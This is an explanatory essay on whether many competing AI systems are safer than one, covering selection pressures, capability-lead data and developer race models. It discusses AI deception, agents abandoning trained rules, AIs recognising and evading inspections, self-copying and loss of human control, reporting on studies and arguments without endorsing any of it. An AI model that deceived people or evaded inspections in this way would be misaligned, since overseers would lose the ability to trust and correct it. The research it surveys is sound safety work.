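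Overlap can exceed 1 if the systems sabotage each other, because an attack can take more room from the victim than the attacker occupies. With capacities of 100 and 80 and an overlap of 1.5 in both directions, whichever system is established first keeps the other out, even if the newcomer has the larger capacity. A head start therefore matters more when AIs attack each other than when they only compete for customers.

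The equations treat capacity and overlap as fixed, but AI developers can change both. A losing developer can copy the winner's methods, which raises its capacity but also increases the overlap between their products. It can also move to a different market within weeks, merge with a rival, or survive for years on money from another business. Customers may also deliberately keep a second supplier. The model is therefore better for showing what coexistence requires than for predicting which AI systems will survive.

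### Reasons to expect many systems, and the replies

The simplest argument that many AI systems will remain is that improvement gets harder. Each further reduction in a language model's errors tends to require many times the previous computing power, so a leader may slow down while its followers are still making easy gains. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* compares feedback loops in technology to an invasive species, which spreads rapidly until it has filled the available territory. These loops also eventually reach a limit.

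People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all of this and still expect one AI to win, because the limit may be far above the level needed to defeat everyone else. Similarly, an invasive species may wipe out the native ones before it reaches the edge of an island.

Physical limits are a stronger reason to expect many AI systems to remain. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and a leader cannot shorten this much by thinking faster. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, examines in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* whether AI could improve rapidly through software alone. AI systems that handled the whole process of developing better AI, from choosing research questions to testing the results, might repeatedly improve the algorithms on existing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence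 Explosion* (2025) adds that other parts of AI development could also produce feedback loops.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* responds to a forecast that AI would raise the pace of AI progress from twice to a hundred times the normal speed within a few years, and calls it very unlikely. The forecast includes the time needed to run experiments and train models, which faster thinking shortens least. A hundredfold speed-up would be hard to get if every idea still needed a month of training to test. But even a much smaller speed-up could give the leader a large advantage, as the tenfold example shows.

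Imitation helps followers because breakthroughs usually build on knowledge that other researchers share. Wu adds that a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. During such a delay, rivals can work on the same idea, and they need only enough power to resist, which should be easier to get than enough to conquer. However, a rival that learns of a better method may need months to rebuild its system around it. Ideas would also spread less if AIs did most of the research, because AIs don't leave to join competitors as human researchers do.

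Specialisation is another reason to expect many systems. A hospital and a video game studio need different things from a model, and the best model for one may be slow or expensive for the other. However, a large language model can already do many unrelated jobs, and its owner can adapt it cheaply for a new one. Specialising in different tasks therefore protects AI systems from competition less than eating different foods protects animals. It protects them most where a capable newcomer would still lack something it needs, such as confidential data or a licence.

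The technologist Ramez Naam, who worked at Microsoft for thirteen years, argues in *Plural AI* (2026) that AI models lack the features that lock people into an operating system. People buying a computer want the operating system that developers write programs for, but a chatbot is no less useful to one person because a friend uses a different one. Switching can also be almost free. Naam thinks competition among several companies with private models already makes monopoly less likely, and that models with published weights reduce the risk further.

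Naam is probably right that these features make it hard for a company to keep its customers after a competitor overtakes it. But if nobody overtakes it, the same features help it, because people who can switch freely can all move to the best model at once. In the ecologists' terms, this is high overlap. His argument is also about markets, and an AI that could disable its rivals would not need to win their customers. Naam says he would reconsider his preference for plural AI if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of human extinction.

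### What the record of leads and lags shows

The lead in AI capability has changed hands often so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of how capable models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks and always for less than 100 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, so some of these leads may have lasted longer.

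Many of the new leading models replaced a model from the same company. According to the release dates in a table that Epoch AI compiled around the beginning of September 2026, the leading company changed nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind led in that period. An OpenAI model led for about 80% of the time between the first and last of these changes, so the companies did compete, but less evenly than nine changes might suggest. The last change is doubtful, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in that table but slightly behind it in another edition of the index.

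Followers are usually months behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the lag at three months and 7 points. But the gap has narrowed on tests of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the leading open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier ones. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

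At today's pace, these lags are short enough for followers to remain serious competitors. If ability doubles every four months, a leader has 2 times the ability of a follower four months behind and 3.4 times that of one seven months behind. If ability doubled every month, the same lags would give the leader 16 and 128 times the follower's ability.

The best score on the index has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, so the index does not yet show runaway progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and of training by trial and error. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress, whether or not AI is doing much of the research.

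AI ability can nevertheless be accelerating when an index shows a straight line, because the line's shape depends on the scale. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, chess programs gained rating points at a roughly constant rate, but each additional point multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so their odds of winning grew exponentially. AI's contribution to research is also hard to separate from people's. Companies already use AI to write code for new systems, find more efficient algorithms and run experiments. But a company whose AI writes most of its code still has to wait for chips and training runs, so the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster research has become.

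The frequent changes of leader since 2024 are good evidence that no company has yet gained a runaway lead, at least among released models. They are weak evidence about the future, because during that period leaders sold access to their best systems and people carried ideas between companies. A leader with automated research might keep both its best systems and its ideas to itself. Its best model might then not appear on any public index, and a three-month lag that was harmless before could become decisive.

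More measurements of the same kind would not fully solve this problem. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whether growth will become explosive depends on how much progress research yields at levels of ability nobody has reached yet. Increasing returns over a few years would be only some evidence for an explosion, and decreasing returns only some evidence against it. The paper therefore proposes that leading companies report their generation times, since these limit how suddenly a gap can open.

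### Merging Western projects into one

Governments could also decide how many leading AI projects there are. Some proposals would merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence into one project, probably with close involvement from the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain that is.

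One argument for merging Western companies' AI projects is that it would remove the pressure on them to race one another. Pooling their computing power might also increase the American lead over China, which would give the United States more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a single large project might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could also find it politically difficult to pause.

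The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend than several separate ones, and more money and government help to defend them. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it sooner and with more effort. If it grew very large, it might employ more people and use more buildings than the separate projects combined, which would give spies more ways in. Forethought expects the merger to make theft harder for most thieves, but perhaps not for China, which would have the skill and a stronger reason to try.

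Forethought's main objection is that the project would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, it would have little reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover misconduct, such as an AI secretly built to obey one person. The government could require the project to share its models and limit what it may do, but a future government, or the project itself once it was powerful enough, could ignore those rules. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, and that pressure is harder to remove than a rule.

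This conclusion depends on how likely the different dangers are. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at under 10%, and accepts that someone who gives more weight to AI takeover, or to the spread of world-ending technology, might reasonably prefer one project. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

Some people support an early merger because they think one project will dominate anyway and it would be better to design it well from the start. Forethought doubts that this is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if the revenue from advanced AI is more than double the cost of developing it, at least two projects could cover their costs. Governments can also stop a leader from getting too far ahead, for example by supervising how it trains and uses its AI, or by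 requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

Forethought's most specific proposal is to make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) of its best model. The rule limits the leader's advantage in effective computing power, so its lead in time would shrink as progress accelerated. If effective computing power doubled every four months, competitors would receive models about 13 months behind the leader's best. If it doubled every month, they would be just over three months behind. A tenfold advantage might still be enough to dominate, and the rule would spread powerful models more widely. It would also have to take effect before the leader became strong enough to refuse to comply.

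## What competition between AI systems selects for

Continued competition between AI systems changes what they are like. Users keep some systems and abandon others, and developers copy whatever succeeds, so the systems in use may eventually be quite different from what anyone set out to build. Whether many AIs are safer than one therefore depends partly on which traits help a system spread.

### Three conditions for natural selection

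The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks concludes that AI systems will meet all three.

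AI systems vary, although models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. Their differences make them useful as backups for one another, but also allow competition to favour some over others. If a thousand agents are identical, competition can't favour the more deceptive ones, because none is more deceptive than the rest.

New models retain traits from earlier ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse successful architectures and datasets. Hendrycks points out that it is enough for each version to resemble the last, even if nothing reproduces. But some traits carry over better than others. A habit of flattering users that came from one batch of feedback may vanish when the developer collects new feedback for the next model.

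AI systems also spread at different rates, as web browsers did, but competition selects for a trait only if that trait affects how many copies people make. Google's Chrome grew because people found it faster and more secure, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same underlying technology. Internet Explorer had survived for years partly because Microsoft stopped people from removing it. An AI assistant that comes with everyone's office software could likewise spread regardless of its character.

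### How quickly a variant spreads

The replicator equation describes what happens when the conditions hold. If a variant makes up a share x of a population, each of its members leaves w copies per round, and the average member of the whole population leaves w̄, then the variant's share in the next round is:

new x = x × w / w̄

Suppose 1% of AI agents flatter their users, and companies run 10% more copies of these agents each round because their users stay longer. The ratio of flatterers to other agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. Flatterers make up 9% of the population after 24 rounds, half after about 48, and 99% after about 96. If companies ran 1% more copies each round instead, flatterers would take about 460 rounds to reach half. If they ran 50% more, it would take about 11.

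The length of a round depends on what people are copying. Completing 48 rounds would take 24 years if companies replaced their large models every six months, but less than a year if they revised their agents' instructions every week. Competition can therefore change how businesses instruct and equip their agents much faster than it changes the underlying models.

The equation applies whether a system gets extra copies because it does good work, persuades people that it does, or is hard to get rid of. Hendrycks gives the example of two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to be running a year later, even if nobody designed it to protect itself.

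A population can also change without any selection. The geneticist George Price separated the two kinds of change in an equation for the average of any trait z, such as how often a system makes false claims:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term is selection, which raises the average if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second covers changes within each line of systems, such as when a developer retrains a model. If half of all sales agents make false claims in 2% of their pitches and the other half in 6%, the average is 4%. If companies then run 10% more copies of the less honest half, selection alone raises the average to 4.1%. If every company instead keeps the same number of agents but retraining adds one percentage point to their rates, the average rises to 5% without selection.

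### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will tend to make the most influential AIs selfish. His argument has five steps:

1. Many different AI agents will exist, and they will meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition will push companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI agents and to supervise them less.
3. As supervision weakens, the question of which AIs spread will depend less on what their designers wanted and more on selection.
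4. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour over altruistic behaviour.
5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are also more capable than people, people could lose control of the future.

Hendrycks expects supervision to weaken gradually. A company at first checks every advertisement that its AI agent writes. After months or years without a serious mistake, it stops checking. Later it just asks for a new campaign and gives the agent a bank account and control over other agents. A competitor that keeps checking everything has higher costs, and this pressure on careful firms is part of what makes it plausible that companies would stop checking.

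Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. This trait evolved without any intention on the fluke's part, because flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants.

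The fourth step is that agents with weaker rules have an advantage because they have more options. Suppose one agent follows the rule "never break the law" and another follows "don't get caught breaking the law". They behave identically most of the time, but the second does better whenever it can gain by breaking the law unnoticed. Hendrycks expects agents with weaker rules to outperform stricter ones for this reason, and also expects successful agents to gain from deceiving people and acquiring power. A few careful developers therefore can't solve the problem, because somebody else will build a less scrupulous agent that outcompetes theirs.

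Selection doesn't require an AI to reason about its survival, or even to have goals. By contrast, the more common argument is that an AI would protect itself because almost any goal is easier to achieve if it keeps running. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a Quillette article by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, notes that most writing on AI catastrophe relies on this common argument and pays surprisingly little attention to evolution.

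The argument is weakest where it moves from a broad meaning of "selfish" to a narrow one. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. In that sense selfish software is already common, since spreadsheets displaced bookkeepers as they spread. But a spreadsheet doesn't lie to its owner or resist being uninstalled, and the danger in the argument's last step comes from systems that do such things. His historical evidence has the same limitation. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, while its successors learned from their own play and were much harder to understand. This is good evidence that competition can favor performance over transparency, but AlphaZero, the game-playing program he uses as an example, was no more inclined to seize power than Deep Blue.

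The option to break rules also gives an agent an advantage only if the law and customers allow it to. If the expected fine exceeds the expected gain, an agent that cheats earns less. A company may also prefer an agent that cannot cheat, since one that deceives regulators might deceive its owner too. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection depends on circumstances, and that sufficiently strong global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle. He also describes an optimistic scenario in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies nearly all advanced AI, so its researchers' intentions shape every system. He considers this highly improbable. It would avoid the problem because rival designs would hardly compete, but everybody would depend on the laboratory staying trustworthy.

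### Breeding and uncontrolled evolution

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher made a related case in *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS). The paper is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, and it distinguishes two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem* scenario, AIs replicate in an open environment without human control, and whatever replicates best becomes common.

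Breeding has made farm animals easier to manage, but HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives a reason to doubt that selection will do the same for AI. Farmers selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that had no bearing on whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a system that plans better may also be better at getting around restrictions.

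The biologists' other main argument is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to escape that control. Antibiotics kill most bacteria, but the resistant ones survive and multiply. Just as bacteria exchange genes for resistance, AI systems could share a method of evading safety tests, for instance if a developer unknowingly trained a new model on text describing it.

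The replicator equation shows how this would work in a market. If manipulative AI systems win 20% more business than honest ones, and inspectors remove a fraction d of the manipulative ones each round, the ratio of manipulative to honest systems is multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − d) each round. If inspectors catch half of the manipulative systems, the ratio falls by 40% each round. But if one variant can recognise an inspection, so that inspectors catch only a tenth of its copies, its ratio to honest systems grows by 8% each round. Starting from one system in 10,000, it would reach half the population in about 120 rounds, while inspections would eliminate the manipulative systems that can't recognise them.

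The team recommends complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. By this calculation, a market with inspectors may need less control than that, because manipulation dies out as long as inspectors remove more than a sixth of even the best-hidden manipulative systems each round. Complete control makes more sense in the ecosystem scenario, where a few escaped copies might start a new population. It would require an authority that could enforce it everywhere, which is close to what Bostrom meant by a singleton changing the fitness function.

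According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence.

### The argument that AI is domesticated

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more closely people direct it towards ends they have chosen. They compare AI with domesticated animals, which breeders selected for docility and obedience, and conclude that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. They agree, however, that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger.

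In an article for Human Progress, Boudry defines domestication as human control over reproduction. By that standard, dogs are domesticated but house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam freely and find their own mates. Some AI developers already use evolutionary methods, generating many variants of a model or its instructions and keeping the best. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts this as domestication too, because people set the tests and decide which variants to keep.

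Boudry made the same case in a letter to PNAS in July 2026, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but says that Müller and his co-authors overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong even under human control. They argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand the inner workings well enough, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophes. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without being explicitly told to, which could make evolution possible, though it isn't evolution itself.

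In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This is true, but a rare defect in a dog affects one animal, while a company can run a million copies of a defective model at the same time. If each copy is used once a day, a failure that happens once in a million uses will happen about once a day.

Müller and colleagues also argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that this kind of precaution has often done harm, for instance when countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused more often. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so in practice they disagree mostly about AI systems that people still control.

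Nobody has established how to tell when people are losing control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until it has measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole agentic system around a model, because a model that can't evolve by itself might still be part of a system that can.

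### When buyers reward what harms them

The comparison with dogs assumes that the people doing the selecting want safe animals and can recognise them. Human Progress mentions an exception, which is that breeders selected pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression against other animals. Boudry takes this as proof that domesticated evolution follows the breeders' desires. An army that buys AI weapons, or a fraudster who buys a persuasive chatbot, will also reward systems that obey their owner and harm other people.

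Buyers can also reward systems that harm their buyers. Hendrycks gives the example of short, addictive videos, which TikTok's competitors imitated because people kept watching them. He also says that people train AI models by rewarding answers they believe to be true. When a person is wrong about something the model gets right, they reward the model for repeating their mistake. A patient who prefers the chatbot that agrees with his own diagnosis selects for agreement, and may never learn that the other chatbot was right.

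Boudry denies that a deployed language model can deceive in the biological sense, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He contrasts it with a moth whose wings imitate something else. The moth intends nothing, but its genes become more common if the imitation works. This contrast fails when a company runs several AI sales agents and makes more copies of whichever sells most. If customers can't check the agents' claims, and exaggeration sells, exaggerating agents become more common because their exaggerations succeed, even though the company fully controls which agents are copied.

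The domestication reply is more convincing about what kind of harm to expect. An AI bred to sell things might mislead customers as a cigarette advertisement does, but it would be serving the seller, and nothing in this process requires it to want power or resist being switched off. Selection by buyers also improves safety when buyers can see a danger and would suffer from it themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner that set fire to carpets would soon stop selling. Buyers' choices offer much less protection against an AI financial adviser that is slightly too optimistic, because each customer has too few conversations with it to notice.

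### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether rewarding success with an audience makes a model less truthful, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose the version they preferred.

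El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that won. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. Finally, they had GPT-4o check texts based on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false claims and other problems. Throughout, they instructed the models to stay truthful. The table gives the results for text feedback.

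| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

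The increases are large in relative terms but mostly small in absolute ones. The 189% rise in false claims in Qwen's social media posts means about three more false posts in every hundred, and the increase for Llama's sales pitches is roughly one more misleading pitch in 300. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require false claims. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers, so some of the false claims may be side effects of the training and may not have helped attract anyone.

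The simulated audience saw only the two texts, not the product description or news article behind them, so it couldn't reward accuracy. Many real customers are in the same position before they buy, but they can return a disappointing product and leave a bad review. El and Zou checked one result with people, who saw pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but it doesn't establish that the false claims were the reason.

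*Moloch's Bargain* is an example of ordinary training on a bad target. Texts competed within each training run, and the preferred ones shaped the model, but no model gained or lost copies because of how it performed. In Price's equation, the whole change falls under the second term. A market could add selection. If customers chose between two randomly assigned sellers, preferred the trained model 56.2% of the time, and sellers expanded in proportion to their sales, the trained model would go from 1% of the market to half in just under 40 rounds. The population could become less honest much sooner if companies all trained their models this way.

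### Agents that learn which rules to ignore

An AI agent can also change after training, because a record of its past results can influence what it does next. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that this can gradually undo the agent's trained behaviour, and they tested the idea in three ways.

In the first test, agents solved mathematics problems either directly, losing 0.2 points, or with a programming tool, losing 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Han and colleagues gave the agents up to five easy problems, kept the results in the agents' instructions, and then tested them on hard ones. A small Qwen model, trained with GRPO (a method that rewards good results) to use the tool, used it on 57% of the hard problems at first but on only 17% after five easy ones. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. GPT-4.1 mini's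 tool use fell less, from 59% to 47%.

The experiment looks more like a bad generalisation from easy problems to hard ones than like selfishness, because an agent that gave up a tool it needed would lose points. Using the tool deducts an extra 0.5 points, so on a hard problem it raises the expected score whenever it increases the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The accuracy figures also fluctuate, so small differences mean little. A version trained with a different method, DPO, scored 43% after two easy problems, 52% after three and 45% after four.

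The second test is closer to evolution because behaviour could spread from one agent to another. Eight agents running Qwen3-8B each decided whether to join a forbidden scheme. If enough agents joined, each participant's capital grew by 20%. If too few joined, it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and earned.

When the scheme needed four members, 77% of untrained agents joined in the first round, compared with 36% of agents that GRPO had trained against joining. But participation in the trained groups then climbed again. In one of them, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the scheme needed six or eight members, early failures often drove participation almost to zero. This is what one would expect if the value of joining depends on how many others join. If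 the other seven agents each had a 36% chance of joining a scheme that needed four members, an agent that joined would succeed about half the time, so chance in the first round could decide what the group did next.

Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods give limited protection against this kind of change, but training worked better in their third test. Two groups of agents bargained over a number, one trying to raise it and the other to lower it. Untrained agents increasingly abandoned their assigned side over six rounds, especially when they were in a small minority. Agents trained with DPO to keep to their side mostly did so throughout.

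None of these tests involved selection among AI systems, because the same agents, with the same weights, took part from start to finish. In the scheme experiment, however, selection may have acted on strategies, because agents could see which choice worked best and imitate it. That satisfies Lewontin's conditions at the level of behaviour, as it does when farmers copy a neighbour's successful crop. The mathematics experiment involved a single agent learning from its own history, which could happen as easily under one dominant AI as under many.

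### Selection among programs that copy themselves

In a newer experiment that used real selection, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) found less selfishness than Hendrycks's argument might suggest. *Tapes Together Strong* started with 16,384 tiny programs, each 32 random bytes long. In every round, each program received 24 units of energy and was paired with another program. Running an instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy ran faster. There was no instruction for reproduction, but programs that happened to write their own code over their partner's could spread, and such programs soon appeared.

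Programs could also steal energy from each other, but a thief received only 80% of what its victim lost. A program that stole 16 units gained 12.8. If both partners stole 16, each ended up 3.2 units worse off than if neither had. In any single meeting, a program got more energy by stealing than by not stealing, whatever its partner did, so a simple version of the selfishness argument would predict a population of thieves.

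Stealing stayed rare in every version of this set-up that Jha and colleagues tried, even though programs met at random and kept no record of earlier meetings. Thieves drained the energy they needed to finish copying, while programs that didn't steal built up reserves. A program with large reserves could run fast enough to overwrite a thief before the thief finished copying. Thieves also remained a minority when the researchers switched off random mutations.

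Even the peaceful programs reproduced by erasing their neighbours. Selection suppressed theft because theft wasted energy that the thieves depended on. The researchers deliberately excluded theft that wasted no energy, which would have removed this disadvantage. Random bytes are also very different from language models with owners and customers. Still, the result refutes the claim that selection always rewards taking from others. It also suggests that competing AIs might restrain themselves towards people as long as they depended on people for electricity, chips or income. Hendrycks expects that dependence to end eventually.

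## How racing between developers affects safety

Developers in a race knowingly take risks, whereas selection can make AI systems more dangerous even if nobody decides to take a risk. A company that would like to test a new model for six months may test it for only two because a competitor will be ready in three.

### A small model of a race

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose n firms race to build a powerful AI, and each picks a speed s between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. The winner's system is safe with probability 1 − s, and only a safe winner gains anything. As a fraction of the prize, a firm's expected gain is:

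gain = (s / total speed) × (1 − s)

If two firms both choose a speed of 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of being safe if it wins, so each expects 45% of the prize. But if one of them speeds up to 0.23, its chance of winning rises to 70%, its chance of being safe falls only to 77%, and its expected gain rises to 54%. The slower firm now expects just 27%, so it speeds up too. Neither has a reason to change its speed again once both reach the equilibrium, which for n firms is:

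s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

The chance of disaster equals the winner's speed, which is 33% with two firms, 44% with five, and close to 50% with very many. With two firms, each ends up expecting 33% of the prize, less than if both had stayed at a speed of 0.1. A firm without rivals would win at any speed, so it would go as slowly as it could.

This result depends on the assumptions that only one firm can win, that more speed always reduces safety, and that firms can't respond to each other's choices. It also assumes that a disaster is no worse for a firm than losing the race, which is hard to believe if the disaster could kill the firm's owners. If a disaster instead causes every firm a loss of d times the value of the prize, the equilibrium speed falls to (n − 1)/(2n − 1 + nd).

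| Cost of a disaster to each firm | Risk with two firms | Risk with five firms |
|---|---|---|
| No more than losing | 33% | 44% |
| The value of the prize | 20% | 29% |
| Ten times the value of the prize | 4% | 7% |

Fear of disaster makes every firm more careful, but five firms are still more dangerous than two.

### Why firms may race at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everyone. When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

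The working paper also identifies a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a rival's disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

The small model can reproduce this. If a disaster costs ten times the prize, each of two firms still expects a slight gain, but each of five expects to lose about half the value of the prize. A firm that dropped out of the five-firm race would expect to lose more, 64% of the prize, because it would have no chance of winning and would still face a 6.4% risk of disaster from the other four. Each firm therefore stays in, although all five would prefer that there were no race.

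*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in its model when the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would strike everyone. In this region, firms deploy as early as possible even though they expect a loss. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, so the greater danger doesn't deter them. In the small model, a worse potential disaster does slow firms down, because each firm can reduce the risk a little by being more careful.

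According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if a firm in the working paper's model convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Giving firms more resources may also help when there are few of them, because they can increase both safety and speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that the effect of extra resources on the danger reverses at the critical market size. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a large enough subsidy to a single developer lets it win the race and still be very safe. This is one argument for merging projects, although everyone would then depend on the favoured developer using its lead for safety.

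### Whether more developers make a race worse

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for differences in capability between teams. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

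If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), provided µ is less than en. With µ and e both equal to 1, this is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. These rise to 67% and 83% if every team knows every capability, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

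More teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if µ is 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% if µ is 5. When µ is 5, capability matters much more than risk-taking, so only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a disaster is least likely with one developer and most likely with two, and each additional developer after that lowers the risk. Developers choose how few restrictions to put on a technology, and a disaster happens if any of them goes beyond an unknown threshold. With more rivals, a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to win the race by doing so, but a disaster would be just as bad for it. In an example where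 the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a disaster, the risk is about 7% with two developers and a little under 5% with five.

The large loss from a disaster can't explain this difference by itself, because more firms increase the risk in the small model even when that loss is ten times the prize. In the small model, only the winner can cause a disaster. A firm with many rivals will probably lose, in which case its recklessness does no harm. In Polborn's model, each firm can cause a disaster whether or not it wins. Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for AI systems that could escape during testing, while the small model fits a race in which only the first finished system is powerful enough to be dangerous.

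Polborn's result also assumes that the newcomers are no keener to win than the existing firms, because the keenest firm determines how reckless all of them are. If one of the five firms valued winning three times as much as the others, the risk would be about 12%, higher than with two firms. There is also always an equilibrium in which every firm is completely reckless, since a careful firm can't prevent a disaster that its rivals are about to cause.

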